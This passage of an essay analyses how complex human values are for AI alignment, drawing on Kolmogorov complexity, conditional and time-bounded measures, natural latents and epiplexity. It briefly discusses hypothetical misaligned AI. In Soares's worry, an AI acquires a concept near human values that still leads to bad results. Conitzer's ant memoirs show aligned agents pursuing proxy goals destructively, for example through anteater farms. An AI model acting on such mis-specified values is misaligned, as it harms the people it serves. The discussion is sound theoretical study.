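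The limit on learning is less robust when it comes to things people learn but cannot report. The senses deliver about 10⁹ bits per second, so if even one bit in 100,000 left a lasting trace, the limit would rise a thousandfold. Zheng and Meister know of no convincing mechanism for this. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to a narrower range of angles. They calculate that this adaptation required only about 2 bits, since the brain applies the same adjustment across the whole visual field. This is a good argument about the statistics of images, but it does not establish that years of watching parents, friends and strangers teach a child equally little.

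Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an English-speaking adult has learned only about 12.5 million bits of information about the language. They allow 300 bits for the meaning of each of 40,000 words and idioms, or 12 million in total, and fewer than 1,000 bits for all of syntax. At the same rate, a thousand words for good and bad things, such as "cruel", "fair" and "friend", would take 300,000 bits, or less than 40 kilobytes. But the 300 bits only pick out a meaning from a space of possible meanings that a mind must already have, and they don't specify what to do when fairness and friendship conflict.

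The table lists the estimates, but only the first two rows cover how much an AI would have to be told about human values.

| Estimate | What it counts | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dearnaley, low | Manuals on zookeeping or parenting | 8 × 10⁸ | 100 MB |
| Dearnaley, high | Illustrated textbooks on 100 subjects | 8 × 10¹² | 1 TB |
| Dearnaley, unlimited computation | Genomes and facts about Earth | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 10 GB |
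| Zheng and Meister, genome | All inherited information | 6 × 10⁹ | 0.75 GB |
| Nielsen | Assumed genetic difference between human and chimpanzee brains | 1.25 × 10⁸ | 16 MB |
| Mollica and Piantadosi | What an adult has learned about English | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 1.5 MB |
| Landauer | Everything an adult remembers | 10⁹ | 125 MB |
| Zheng and Meister, learning | A century at 10 bits per second | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 4 GB |
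| Zheng and Meister, synapses | Raw capacity of the brain | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 62.5 TB |

### The capacity share

Dividing Dearnaley's range by the brain's raw capacity gives the capacity share that the size argument needs:

10⁸ ÷ (6.25 × 10¹³) ≈ 0.0002%

10¹² ÷ (6.25 × 10¹³) ≈ 2%

On these figures, human values would take up at most about a fiftieth of a brain's capacity, and perhaps less than a five-hundred-thousandth. In a mind with 1,000 times the capacity, or 62,500 terabytes, the same description of 100 megabytes to a terabyte would take up between 0.0000002 and 0.002 per cent.

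Even for the human brain, the small percentages are misleading because they divide useful content by raw hardware. If the brain's useful content is about 5 gigabytes, as Zheng and Meister's figures imply, then Dearnaley's low estimate is 2 per cent of that content and his high estimate is 200 times as large as it. No individual has learned everything in his hundred bookcases, which hold the knowledge of many specialists. Even the low estimate would fill four-fifths of Landauer's 125 megabytes for an adult's learned memory. Parents presumably retain much less than the manuals contain, or rely more on instinct than Dearnaley supposes.

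The alternative is to compare hardware with hardware, but nobody knows what share of its synapses a brain uses for its values. Zheng and Meister observe that a brain's raw capacity is about 10,000 times what it needs to represent, which leaves plenty of room for inefficient storage. If a brain stored its values at that ratio, 100 megabytes of content would occupy a terabyte of synapses, or 2 per cent of the total. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because their hardware has far more capacity than their memories need. A superintelligence might use its own memory inefficiently for similar reasons, so human values might take up a larger share of it than the simple division suggests.

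### A few values, or values without limit

Some writers think these numbers measure the wrong thing. If evolution squeezed motivation into a few narrow channels, as one view holds, the generators would be much smaller than the genome. Wei Dai accepts that human values are complex, but suggests in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* that an AI might not need most of them. He imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a desire to fill the universe with pure pleasure that outweighs the rest by orders of magnitude. The alien would behave like a human until it gained the power to satisfy this desire. A superintelligence that inherited its values would create a very simple future.

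Dai suspects that humans may resemble the alien. Most human wants do not keep growing in value as resources grow, and a galaxy could easily satisfy them. If only a few human values do keep growing, those few will determine what happens to almost everything, and an AI with just those values might achieve nearly all that people want. Perhaps someone could even write those few values by hand.

He is unsure whether this is true, and points out that it assumes values add together. If a value that is easy to satisfy multiplies another one, leaving it out could reduce the total to nothing. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom is an example, because the desire for variety may be one of the values that do not grow with resources. The values that keep growing may also be hard to describe. For example, "more worthwhile lives" is a short phrase, but defining it involves most of the original difficulty.

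A commenter on Dai's essay objects that value could be simple even though human brains are not, if moral truths exist independently of human psychology. The commenter cites a survey in which 56.3 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that such truths exist, and 27.7 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. Another commenter found a narrower margin among specialists, 42.5 to 38.2 per cent. But realism does not imply that moral truths are simple, and many realists think these truths depend on facts about human beings. A short moral theory would also count as a value specification only if people came to accept its rankings on reflection.

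Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, holds that the number of relevant values has no limit. Someone choosing a product might first consider its safety, beauty and effect on the environment, then its price, reliability and bulk, the effort of getting it, and whether the seller deserves support. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, the buyer would have to score each product on every criterion, decide how much each criterion matters, and account for how the criteria interact. Heylighen concludes that it is impossible to specify a mathematically complete utility function, a formula that assigns a value to every outcome.

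His 24 criteria have about 16.8 million possible combinations, and giving each combination its own 10-bit weight would take 168 million bits, or 21 megabytes. That is less than Dearnaley's low estimate, though it leaves out the rules for scoring a product. With 48 criteria, the same table would need about 350 terabytes, more than five times the raw capacity of a brain. Yet people do make choices that involve 48 considerations, so their brains must use something much shorter than a full table, and a specification could use it too.

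Heylighen's argument is stronger as a claim about computation, since no physical computer could work through every combination of circumstances that might affect a decision. He is also right that people discover new considerations as they reflect. A finite procedure could in principle generate unlimited new considerations, but nobody knows how long that procedure would have to be.

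## Complexity relative to what a mind already knows

The number of bits needed to describe something depends on the language used. The difference between ordinary programming languages is usually small enough to ignore. It can be enormous when the "language" is the concepts of a mind that already knows a great deal about people, and a superintelligence might well be such a mind.

### How far two reference machines can disagree

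The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine can change a Kolmogorov complexity. For any two universal machines A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof is short. Since A is universal, some program makes it imitate B. Let K_A(B) be the length of the shortest such program. If we put that program in front of the shortest program that outputs x on B, machine A will output x as well. Therefore

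K_A(x) ≤ K_A(B) + K_B(x).

The same result holds with A and B swapped, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters. The online notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) points out that the constant does not depend on the string. An interpreter for a small programming language may take only a few kilobytes, so switching to that language would barely change the length of a one-gigabyte description.

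But the theorem places no upper limit on c. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. Let s be a record of a million coin tosses, whose shortest program on a natural machine is about a million bits long. A second machine prints s when its input is 0. When its input starts with 1, it runs the rest as the natural machine would. The second machine is also universal, and its other programs are only one bit longer than the natural machine's, but on it K(s) is 1.

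*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a similar trick for giving any chosen string a short program, and adds that a tailor-made language could even make a row of zeros more complex than any other string.

Nobody would choose these machines for ordinary work, but a mind that has learned from a large library resembles them, because a program that imitates it must contain whatever it learned. If this learned model of the world compresses to 100 gigabytes, the constant between a bare programming language and the mind could be as large as 800 billion bits, a thousand times Dearnaley's low estimate. With a constant that large, we cannot use the invariance theorem to determine whether the description of human values is long or short relative to the mind.

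### The search for a natural machine

If one reference machine were the natural one, we could measure the complexity of human values on it and ignore the others. Müller tried to find a natural weighting of machines, using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. In his example, the machine with s built in needs one extra bit to imitate the natural one, but the natural one needs about a million bits to imitate it.

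He turned this idea into a random walk. Fixing the first bit of a universal computer's input gives another computer, which takes the remaining bits as its input. A coin toss decides each bit, unless one of the two values would lead to a computer that is no longer universal. If the walk eventually spent a stable share of its time at each computer, those shares could serve as natural weights. The complexity of a string would then follow from its average probability over all the computers, using those weights.

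No such stable shares exist for the set of all universal computers. Müller proves this by constructing an endless sequence of computers, each a modified copy of the one before. The walk moves from one to the next with probability 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. These probabilities multiply to about 0.29, which is the minimum chance that a walk starting at the first computer follows the sequence for ever and never returns. Stable shares exist for some smaller sets of computers, but someone would have to choose which set to use.

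Müller argues that other attempts will also fail, because anyone who describes an object as a string must first choose an encoding. A physicist recording the state of a gas, for example, can list either the particles' positions or their velocities first. Changing the encoding renames every possible state, and nothing in the mathematics makes one set of names the true one. This argument covers all conceivable schemes and is less conclusive than his proof about the random walk. Choosing the machine with the shortest description has the same problem, because we would need a language in which to measure that description.

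People who say that human values are complex only relative to some machine are therefore right, but this doesn't make the values easy to specify. The machine with s built in makes a million random bits simple only because someone has already put them all inside it.

### Conditional complexity

Let V be a value specification and M a complete description of a mind, including everything it has learned. The conditional complexity K(V|M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs V on a fixed reference machine when given M as input.

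*Hamlet* shows how much prior knowledge can shorten a description. The play has about 30,000 words, or roughly 170,000 characters. A machine that knows only the alphabet and the space needs almost 5 bits per character, or about 800,000 bits. With a good statistical model of English, it needs about one bit per character, or 170,000 bits. If it already has the texts of Shakespeare's 37 plays, five or six bits are enough to identify *Hamlet*.

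No procedure can compute K(V|M) in general, for the same reason that none can compute K(V). A practical substitute is the code length −log₂ P(V), where P(V) is the probability the mind assigns to V. Something with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10 bits, and something the mind considers certain takes none.

The substitute works because short codewords are scarce. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the values of 2 to the power of minus each codeword's length add up to at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. The best strategy is to give the short codewords to the likeliest items. A set of notes on the subject, *algo info theory*, states that the average length can then come within one bit of the theoretical minimum. Anyone who has M can compute the mind's probabilities and decode the message, so

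K(V|M) ≤ −log₂ P(V) + a constant.

The code length may be much larger than K(V|M) if the mind has missed a pattern. A mind that has not recognised the digits of pi needs about 3.3 bits to encode each new digit. A mind with more time to think might notice the pattern.

Probabilities also account for the many ways to express the same thing. The essay *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that something can be simple because many programs produce it, which the length of the shortest program doesn't capture. Suppose that 1,024 different wordings of a value specification would all rank outcomes identically, and that the mind gives each wording a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Specifying one particular wording takes 50 bits, but specifying any one of them takes only 40, because their combined probability is 2⁻⁴⁰. In the ideal case, where the probabilities come from feeding random programs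 to a universal machine, this reduction never exceeds a constant.

Nobody has written V down, so we can't ask a mind what probability it gives V, but we can ask it to predict people's judgements about particular cases. If it guesses at random between yes and no, encoding 1,000 judgements takes 1,000 bits. If it gives 99 per cent probability to its answer each time and is right 990 times, the judgements need about 81 bits, of which about 66 come from the ten mistakes. Even with a low total, the mind could be wrong about the ten cases that matter most.

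### Where the complexity goes

A simple inequality connects K(V|M) to the complexity of the values on their own. Take the shortest program that outputs M and the shortest program that turns M into V. Add a short instruction to run the first and pass its output to the second. The result is a program for V, so

K(V) ≤ K(M) + K(V|M) + O(1).

The O(1) stands for the length of that instruction, which is the same for every V and M. (The programs need to mark where they end, or the machine could not tell them apart.)

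We can rearrange this to see what a short conditional description requires:

K(M) ≥ K(V) − K(V|M) − O(1).

Suppose K(V) is 800 million bits, Dearnaley's low figure, and 1,000 bits would be enough to specify human values to a particular mind M. The complexity of M must then be at least about 800 million bits. The difference K(V) − K(V|M) measures how much of V the mind already contains. Up to a small correction, this difference is the algorithmic mutual information between V and M. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) compares algorithmic mutual information with its counterpart in ordinary information theory.

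The move can still make a great difference to the people who build the mind, because they don't have to write M by hand if the mind can learn it from books, recordings and conversation. The inequality is also only a minimum requirement. If a mind has a trillion bits of knowledge about protein folding and none about people, K(V|M) will be almost as large as K(V).

### Soares's concept-language criterion

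Nate Soares applies similar reasoning to alignment in the discussion from which Barnett took the remark about AIs reading Wikipedia. Soares agrees that "algorithmic complexity" is a misleading term here. He argues that once designers have a reliable method of setting an AI's preferences, what matters is whether the right concept of value has a short description in the AI's own conceptual language, which develops in response to everything the AI has observed. A concept could therefore be simple relative to those observations but complex relative to a standard reference machine, such as the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language.

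Soares accepts that human values might turn out to be simple relative to the AI's history, and that their complexity would then be little obstacle to alignment. He would still call them complex and say that this had turned out not to matter much, though he wouldn't object if others called them simple in that relative sense. He also concedes that one possible reason for pessimism does not apply to language models. An AI that grew from a small mathematical seed with little exposure to people might find humanity completely foreign, but a model trained on human writing would not.

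He doesn't particularly expect the favourable outcome. He thinks language models provide little evidence yet about whether the concepts they acquire are compact or correct. He compares them to monkeys, which evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on genes. Monkeys have no concept of fitness, even though their history contained a great deal of evidence about it. He also expects there to be many concepts close to the right one, so an AI could acquire one that is close to human values but still leads to bad results.

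The person he was debating replied that concepts are just the meanings of words, so a model that understands human text well must understand human concepts. They said monkeys lack the concept of genetic fitness because they reason poorly about unobservable things like genes, and that humans lacked it too until recently. This is a good answer to the monkey example, since a capable AI would not share that weakness, but it doesn't remove the doubt about correctness. People use the word "good" fluently but disagree about hard cases, and a model could match their usage perfectly without having a concept that settles those cases as people would on reflection.

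### Intelligence without information about humans

The size argument expected a more intelligent mind to find human values simpler. Conditional complexity depends much more on what the mind has observed. Suppose a training program A processes data D and produces the mind M. Someone who has D could run A to obtain M, and then use the shortest program that turns M into V. This means that K(V|D) can't exceed K(A) + K(V|M) by more than a constant, and therefore

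K(V|M) ≥ K(V|D) − K(A) − O(1).

If D contains no information about humans, K(V|D) is about equal to K(V), and the mind can save at most the length of its own training program. For a one-megabyte program that is 8 million bits, or 1 per cent of Dearnaley's low estimate. The saving would normally be much smaller, because little of the program would concern people. A programmer could put a long description of human values into A, but that would be writing the values down by hand. The inequality does not include the mind's speed or how long it thinks.

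A brilliant mind that had never encountered humans might still deduce that social animals often punish cheats, protect their young and keep track of who has helped them. But anything that a short program can derive from general principles adds little to K(V). Most of the length must come from facts that could have been otherwise, such as what people find funny, which tastes and sounds they enjoy, and how they grieve. Intelligence alone can't supply these facts, because a mind can reason about every possible species without learning which of them lives on Earth.

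Intelligence helps a mind that has relevant data. A weak learner may read a whole library and miss patterns that would shorten its description of human values, while a stronger learner finds more of them and gets closer to the shortest description the library allows. But a less intelligent mind that has read widely about people could still have a much smaller K(V|M) than a superintelligence that knows only physics and mathematics.

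Observation may be unable to supply some kinds of information about humans. Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers an AI that surpasses people intellectually in every way but has no access to what being human is like. Conitzer compares it to the scientist in ai philosophical example who knows everything about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. He suggests that people might be able to give such an AI the missing information in advance, or continue to provide it. This gap would matter for a value specification only if it made human rankings harder to predict, and the colour scientist can still work out which objects other people will call red.

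### Natural latents

A superintelligence trained on human data would have the information, but its concepts might organise that information very differently from ours. Wentworth, who distinguished values from their generators, has studied when two minds can be sure of translating between their concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who build models of the same environment. Their models contain latent variables, which are quantities that explain observations without being observed directly. The mathematics uses two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and these conditions:

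- **Agreement:** Alice's and Bob's models assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Temperature is the standard example. Two separate portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so a physicist can measure it in either one. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in one portion reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

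Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree about X₁ and X₂ and each have a latent that mediates between the two. They prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. A natural latent can be worked out from either observable, so it is part of what X₁ and X₂ share. Anything the two observables share must pass through Bob's latent, so his latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂, and Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if each observable determines it.

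These results also hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips the same coin another 1,000 times. The second batch of flips leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first. Their theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

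This gives some reason to expect that a superintelligence would retain human concepts even if it had better ones. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents will often be useful to minds that can pass only limited information between their parts, and to minds with unreliable inputs. They also observe that babies learn words from a handful of examples. So few examples carry little information, so a baby must already have most of the concept before hearing the word. This is strong evidence that humans share concepts with each other, but weaker evidence that an AI would share them, because babies have the same brain design as the adults who teach them.

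The theorem could partly apply to values that most people share. Let X₁ and X₂ be life in two distant cities. An observer of either city could learn that people there love their children and dislike pain. If a superintelligence agrees with us about the two cities and has a latent that explains everything they have in common, that latent must contain this information. But the latent must also contain everything else the cities share, from gravity to the history of trade, so someone would still have to pick out the values.

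A translation can exist and still be very long. Alice's latent may be a function of Bob's, but the function could be an enormous table that matches his labels to hers, like the renaming in Müller's argument. K(V|M) could therefore be large even though M determines V. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle, and leave the agents to work out which words refer to which latents.

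The conditions may also fail for human values. Natural latents do not exist for every pair of observables, and a superintelligence would predict human behaviour much better than humans do, so it might disagree with them about X₁ and X₂. A value specification also has to rank outcomes nobody has observed, such as societies unlike any in history. Two minds could agree completely about existing cities yet extend the idea of a good life to such societies in different ways.

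Some researchers have a less formal reason to expect shared concepts. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the multitask hypothesis, which says that fewer ways of representing the world work for many tasks than for a few. If so, minds with broad abilities would have less room to differ. But a superintelligence would do many tasks that no human can, so several superintelligences might converge on concepts that resemble one another's but not ours. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the claim that different systems share a structure from the claim that the structure represents the world accurately, since humans and AIs could share a mistaken concept.

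### Conitzer's ants

Conitzer worries about the opposite failure, in which a stronger mind understands our concepts but they are too narrow to guide it. He imagines that ants have managed to align humans with the ants' interests, as the ants conceive of them, and describes the results in seven short memoirs by the humans.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, and when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do. In the second memoir, the humans have more freedom and a reward for killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals next to ant colonies so that the humans can kill the anteaters there. The ants couldn't have foreseen this and can't understand what an anteater farm is.

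Tighter restrictions prevent the farms but also most of the help. If the humans may only inform the ants, they can report where food is but can't explain infection. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal. In another memoir, the ant hill is sacred and nobody may change it, so humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants that can never leave Earth. Finally, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides they would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, though its members disagree.

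Ant concepts might well still have short descriptions for a human mind, since a biologist can describe an ant's trails, alarm signals and enemies more precisely than any ant could. Similarly, the story is compatible with a superintelligence whose concepts include all of ours. Conitzer argues that the weaker mind's concepts may not determine what the stronger mind should do with its new options.

Some of the memoirs depend on judging actions by whether ants would recognise them. But a value specification ranks outcomes, and an ant that can't understand an antifungal may still be better off by its own standards in a living colony than in a dead one. People already judge new medical treatments this way, by whether patients live longer and suffer less, without understanding the chemistry. This answers the antifungal case fairly well but doesn't help with the Council, because near-light travel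 changes what a colony's life is like and ants have no standard for comparing the two lives. Conitzer doubts that it is even meaningful to ask what they would want, since ants that could understand the question would have to be different creatures.

Humans may be in a better position than ants, because we have language and can learn new concepts. Conitzer considers the possibility that even a superintelligence might not be so far ahead that people couldn't contribute to decisions, given a lot of effort and help. He thinks this is more plausible if culture and AI assistance keep extending what humans can understand, but he sees no grounds for confidence. He notes that a century after quantum physics was developed, people have made little progress towards understanding it intuitively. If some of a superintelligence's options are permanently beyond human understanding, human reflection may not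 rank them. K(V|M) would then be undefined for those options, because there would be no complete V to describe.

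## Complexity relative to computing power

A mind with more computing power can use shorter descriptions, even if it has observed nothing new. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't reflect this advantage because it ignores running time. A program that outputs human values after a trillion years counts the same as an equally long program that outputs them in a second, although a real mind could use only the fast one.

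### Saving length by spending time

Time-bounded complexity takes running time into account. For a string x and a limit of t steps, it is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within the limit:

K^t(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x within t steps }.

Here U is the reference machine and |p| is the length of program p in bits. *Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026) lets t depend on the length of x, as the computer scientist Michael Sipser did, since a longer string takes longer to print.

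A program that finishes within a thousand steps also finishes within a million. Raising the step limit t can therefore add programs to choose from but never removes any, so K^t(x) falls or stays the same. Once t is large enough for the shortest program that outputs x to finish, K^t(x) equals K(x).

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are both short, and together they are enough to produce a superhuman player, given thousands of hours on specialised chips. Anyone without that much computing time needs the trained network, which takes up megabytes.

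Thinking longer can help a mind M in the same way, even if the conditional complexity K(V|M) of a value specification V hardly changes. M may already imply V, but deriving V could take a century of computation. Once the mind has done that computation and stored the result, a short program can retrieve V at once.

### A billion bits from a short seed

A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long string. One such generator could turn a 256-bit seed into a billion-bit file that looks like a record of coin tosses. If the generator's code takes 10,000 bits, the code and seed together describe the whole file in 10,256 bits. An observer who can't discover the seed has to store nearly all of the billion bits. If the file instead recorded a billion real coin tosses, almost certainly no observer, however powerful, could shorten it by more than a few bits.

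The weak observer can't tell which file is which. Cryptographers require that no polynomial-time test (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) can distinguish a generator's output from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, although modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, we can't tell from failed attempts to compress human values which of the two files those values resemble.

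The longer the seed, the stronger the other observer must be. A 40-bit seed has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tests a thousand a second needs 35 years to try them all, and one that tests a billion a second needs 18 minutes. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and even 10¹⁸ tests a second would take more than 10⁵¹ years. A superintelligence would almost certainly have to find a flaw in the generator rather than try every seed.

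K^t doesn't measure the weak observer's difficulty. As Finzi and colleagues point out, the generator runs quickly, so its output has a small K^t even when t is modest. K^t limits the time needed to unpack a description, but not the time needed to find one. With more computing power, a mind may be able to run a long computation that someone has specified for it, or discover a short description that nobody else has found.

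### Levin's Kt

In 1984 the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that has no fixed time limit and adds a charge for running time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it as

Kt(x) = min { |p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : U(p) outputs x in at most t steps }.

The brackets around the logarithm round it up to a whole number. Doubling the running time adds one bit, so a program that is ten bits shorter gives a lower total if it takes less than about 1,000 times as long. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives simple limits on Kt(x). It is at least the logarithm of the length of x, because a program needs time to write x down. It is at most the length of x plus that logarithm plus a constant, because a program can contain x. For a billion-bit file, the limits are about 30 bits and slightly more than a billion bits.

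The logarithm makes sense for an observer who has to search for the program. Trying every program of length |p| for t steps takes 2^|p| × t steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is |p| + log₂ t. Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time an exhaustive search would take. Kt is less suitable when the program is already known, because the observer then mainly needs time to run it.

### Logical depth

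In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett measures the amount of computation in an object's history. He proposed this measure, logical depth, to separate organised things, such as living bodies, from merely random ones. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes his first attempt at a definition, the running time of the shortest program for an object x. This definition would be misleading if a program a few bits longer ran much faster, so his next version allowed programs up to s bits longer than the shortest.

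The definition in *Complexity in the Universe* uses probabilities. Suppose a monkey types a random program into a universal computer. Let P(x) be the probability that the program outputs x and halts, and let P_t(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t deep with b bits of confidence if

P_t(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ.

With b = 20, programs that finish within t steps account for less than about a millionth of the probability of x, so x is very unlikely to have had a short computational history.

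A record of coin tosses is shallow because a program can do no better than print it, which is fast. A row of zeros is also shallow, since a short loop produces it. A pseudorandom file is shallow too, because it is easy to generate, even though it is hard to analyse. A fossil is deep, according to Bennett, because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. An old rock need not be deep if a computer could quickly reproduce its ageing. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes Bennett's description of a deep structure as "superficially random but subtly redundant".

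Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one except by an unlikely accident. Human values are probably deep, since they came from a long evolutionary and cultural history. If so, a mind that starts with only the laws of physics and some random numbers can't arrive at them quickly, even with an excellent program. A genome is a better starting point because evolution has already done much of the computation. A library about human life is better still, and copying it takes very little time.

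### The genome and the textbooks

Dearnaley's two ways of describing human values to an AI differ in how much computation they leave to the AI. The genomes and facts about Earth take about 80 billion bits, but the AI has to simulate whole societies to learn anything from them. Textbooks require much less computation because people have already lived in societies and written down what they learned. His lower estimates for textbooks are below 80 billion bits, but they cover only what an AI would need to start learning.

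The simulation would take roughly 10³⁴ operations if it needs one operation per second for each of the 10¹⁴ synapses in a brain and covers about 10¹¹ people, roughly everyone who has ever lived, for 30 years each. This doesn't include simulating bodies, weather or crops. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 300 million years.

Kt would add only 113 bits for all this work, which is negligible next to 80 billion. It adds so little because an exhaustive search for the genome data would take vastly longer than the simulation. But biologists can sequence a genome instead of searching for it, so K^t is the better guide. On these figures, a mind that can perform more than 10³⁴ operations could use either the genome description or something closer to the textbooks, while a mind limited to fewer could use only the latter.

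The simulated societies would have their own religions, wars and friendships rather than repeat actual history, so the simulation would show what humans tend to value but not exactly what people now alive value. To learn that, the AI would need records of what happened on Earth, which add to the length. A detailed enough simulation would also contain people who could suffer, which was part of Yudkowsky's reason for excluding such methods.

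### If simple laws generate everything

The genome may be far from the shortest description. Human beings arose through physical processes, so a program with unlimited time could start from the laws of physics and simulate the universe until humans appear. Informal guesses at the length of the known laws range from about 500 bits to a few tens of thousands. Someone could conclude that human values have almost no complexity of their own and look complex only to minds that lack the computing power to run the simulation.

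But such a program outputs a whole universe, and a description of human values also has to say where the humans are in it. Hutter (2009) argues in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that any theory of the whole universe also needs a description of the observer's location. The quantity to minimise is then the combined length of the theory and that description.

Hutter shows why with an extreme case. A tiny program can write out the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one endless string. If a finite string of bits can record our universe, that record appears somewhere in the output, so the program is in a sense a theory of everything. But to find the record, someone has to specify which number it is, and that number is the record itself, so giving the location takes as many bits as writing out the universe.

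In a universe like ours, the number of bits needed to specify the location depends on whether the laws of physics are deterministic. If those laws and a simple initial state determine everything, a few hundred bits could be enough. The observable universe contains about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so around 330 bits can pick out one cubic metre during one second. A program could then find a human brain, but it would still need a rule for reading values from the brain.

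If some events are truly random, the laws of physics don't determine which mutations occurred or which of two early humans survived a fever. The description has to include the outcome of every such event that affected human values. In some interpretations of quantum mechanics, every outcome happens in its own branch of reality, but then the description must specify which branch is ours. Either way, an event with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit to the description. So for an observer without limits, whether human values resemble the pseudorandom file or the coin tosses depends partly on an unsettled question in physics.

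This question makes little difference to any mind that could exist. Finzi and colleagues accept that directly simulating basic physics might provide a much simpler model of natural data, but they think it probably requires too much computation for any physically possible observer. Even a superintelligence would have to treat most accidents of human history as if they were random.

### Usable information

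K^t and Kt apply to one string at a time and require its exact reproduction. In practice, people would care more about how well a mind can predict human judgements from the evidence it has. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for this. Let F be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. Given evidence x, each rule f in F assigns a probability f(y|x) to every possible answer y. The observer's uncertainty is the lowest average code length that any of these rules can achieve:

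H_F(Y|X) = min over f in F of the average of −log₂ f(y|x).

If H_F(Y) is the uncertainty without any evidence, the usable information that X provides about Y is

I_F(X→Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y|X).

When F contains every possible rule, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information. Adding rules to F can never increase the uncertainty, so a more capable observer predicts at least as well. The usable information may still go down, because better rules can also improve the observer's predictions without evidence.

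Computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Ordinary information theory counts everything the messages contain about the opponent's plans, since an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing until someone decrypts them. Usable information can also be much greater in one direction than the other. For example, it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to find them from their product.

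For human values, let Y be someone's yes-or-no judgement about a case on which people divide evenly, so that Y carries one bit of uncertainty. A complete scan of the person's brain provides no usable information to an observer who can't interpret it. An observer who can use the scan to predict the answer correctly 99 per cent of the time, and knows how reliable the prediction is, gets about 0.92 bits from it. An interview might give the weaker observer half a bit, because the person's own brain has already put some of the information into sentences. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can contain a lot of information about something in a form that a particular predictor can't use.

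This measure has the advantage that researchers can estimate it from samples. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the estimate's error, and for many sets of rules, quadrupling the sample halves that limit. But the measure doesn't include the length of the prediction rule, so the length of an enormous table of human judgements would add nothing to the measured complexity if F included the table. Finzi and colleagues add that the measure restricts the time available to make a prediction but not the time needed to find the rule. The measured complexity might therefore depend on a rule that the observer could never have discovered.

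### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues include the length of the rule in their own measure, epiplexity, a name they formed from "epistemic complexity". They consider programs that can assign probabilities to data, and generate similar data, within a time limit T. For random data X, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(x).

The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P* and measures the structure the observer can find. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with P* and measures what still looks random to the observer. Their sum is the length of the observer's best total description, which a larger T can never increase.

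This measure correctly describes how the billion-bit file looks to the weak observer. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for polynomial-time observers, the output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. To the weak observer, the file looks like a billion random bits with nothing to learn, just as real coin tosses do.

They also trained language models on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. The models saw a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the pattern is regular, and the models quickly learned it. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, so nearly everything in the data counted as noise. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power, and the data had high epiplexity.

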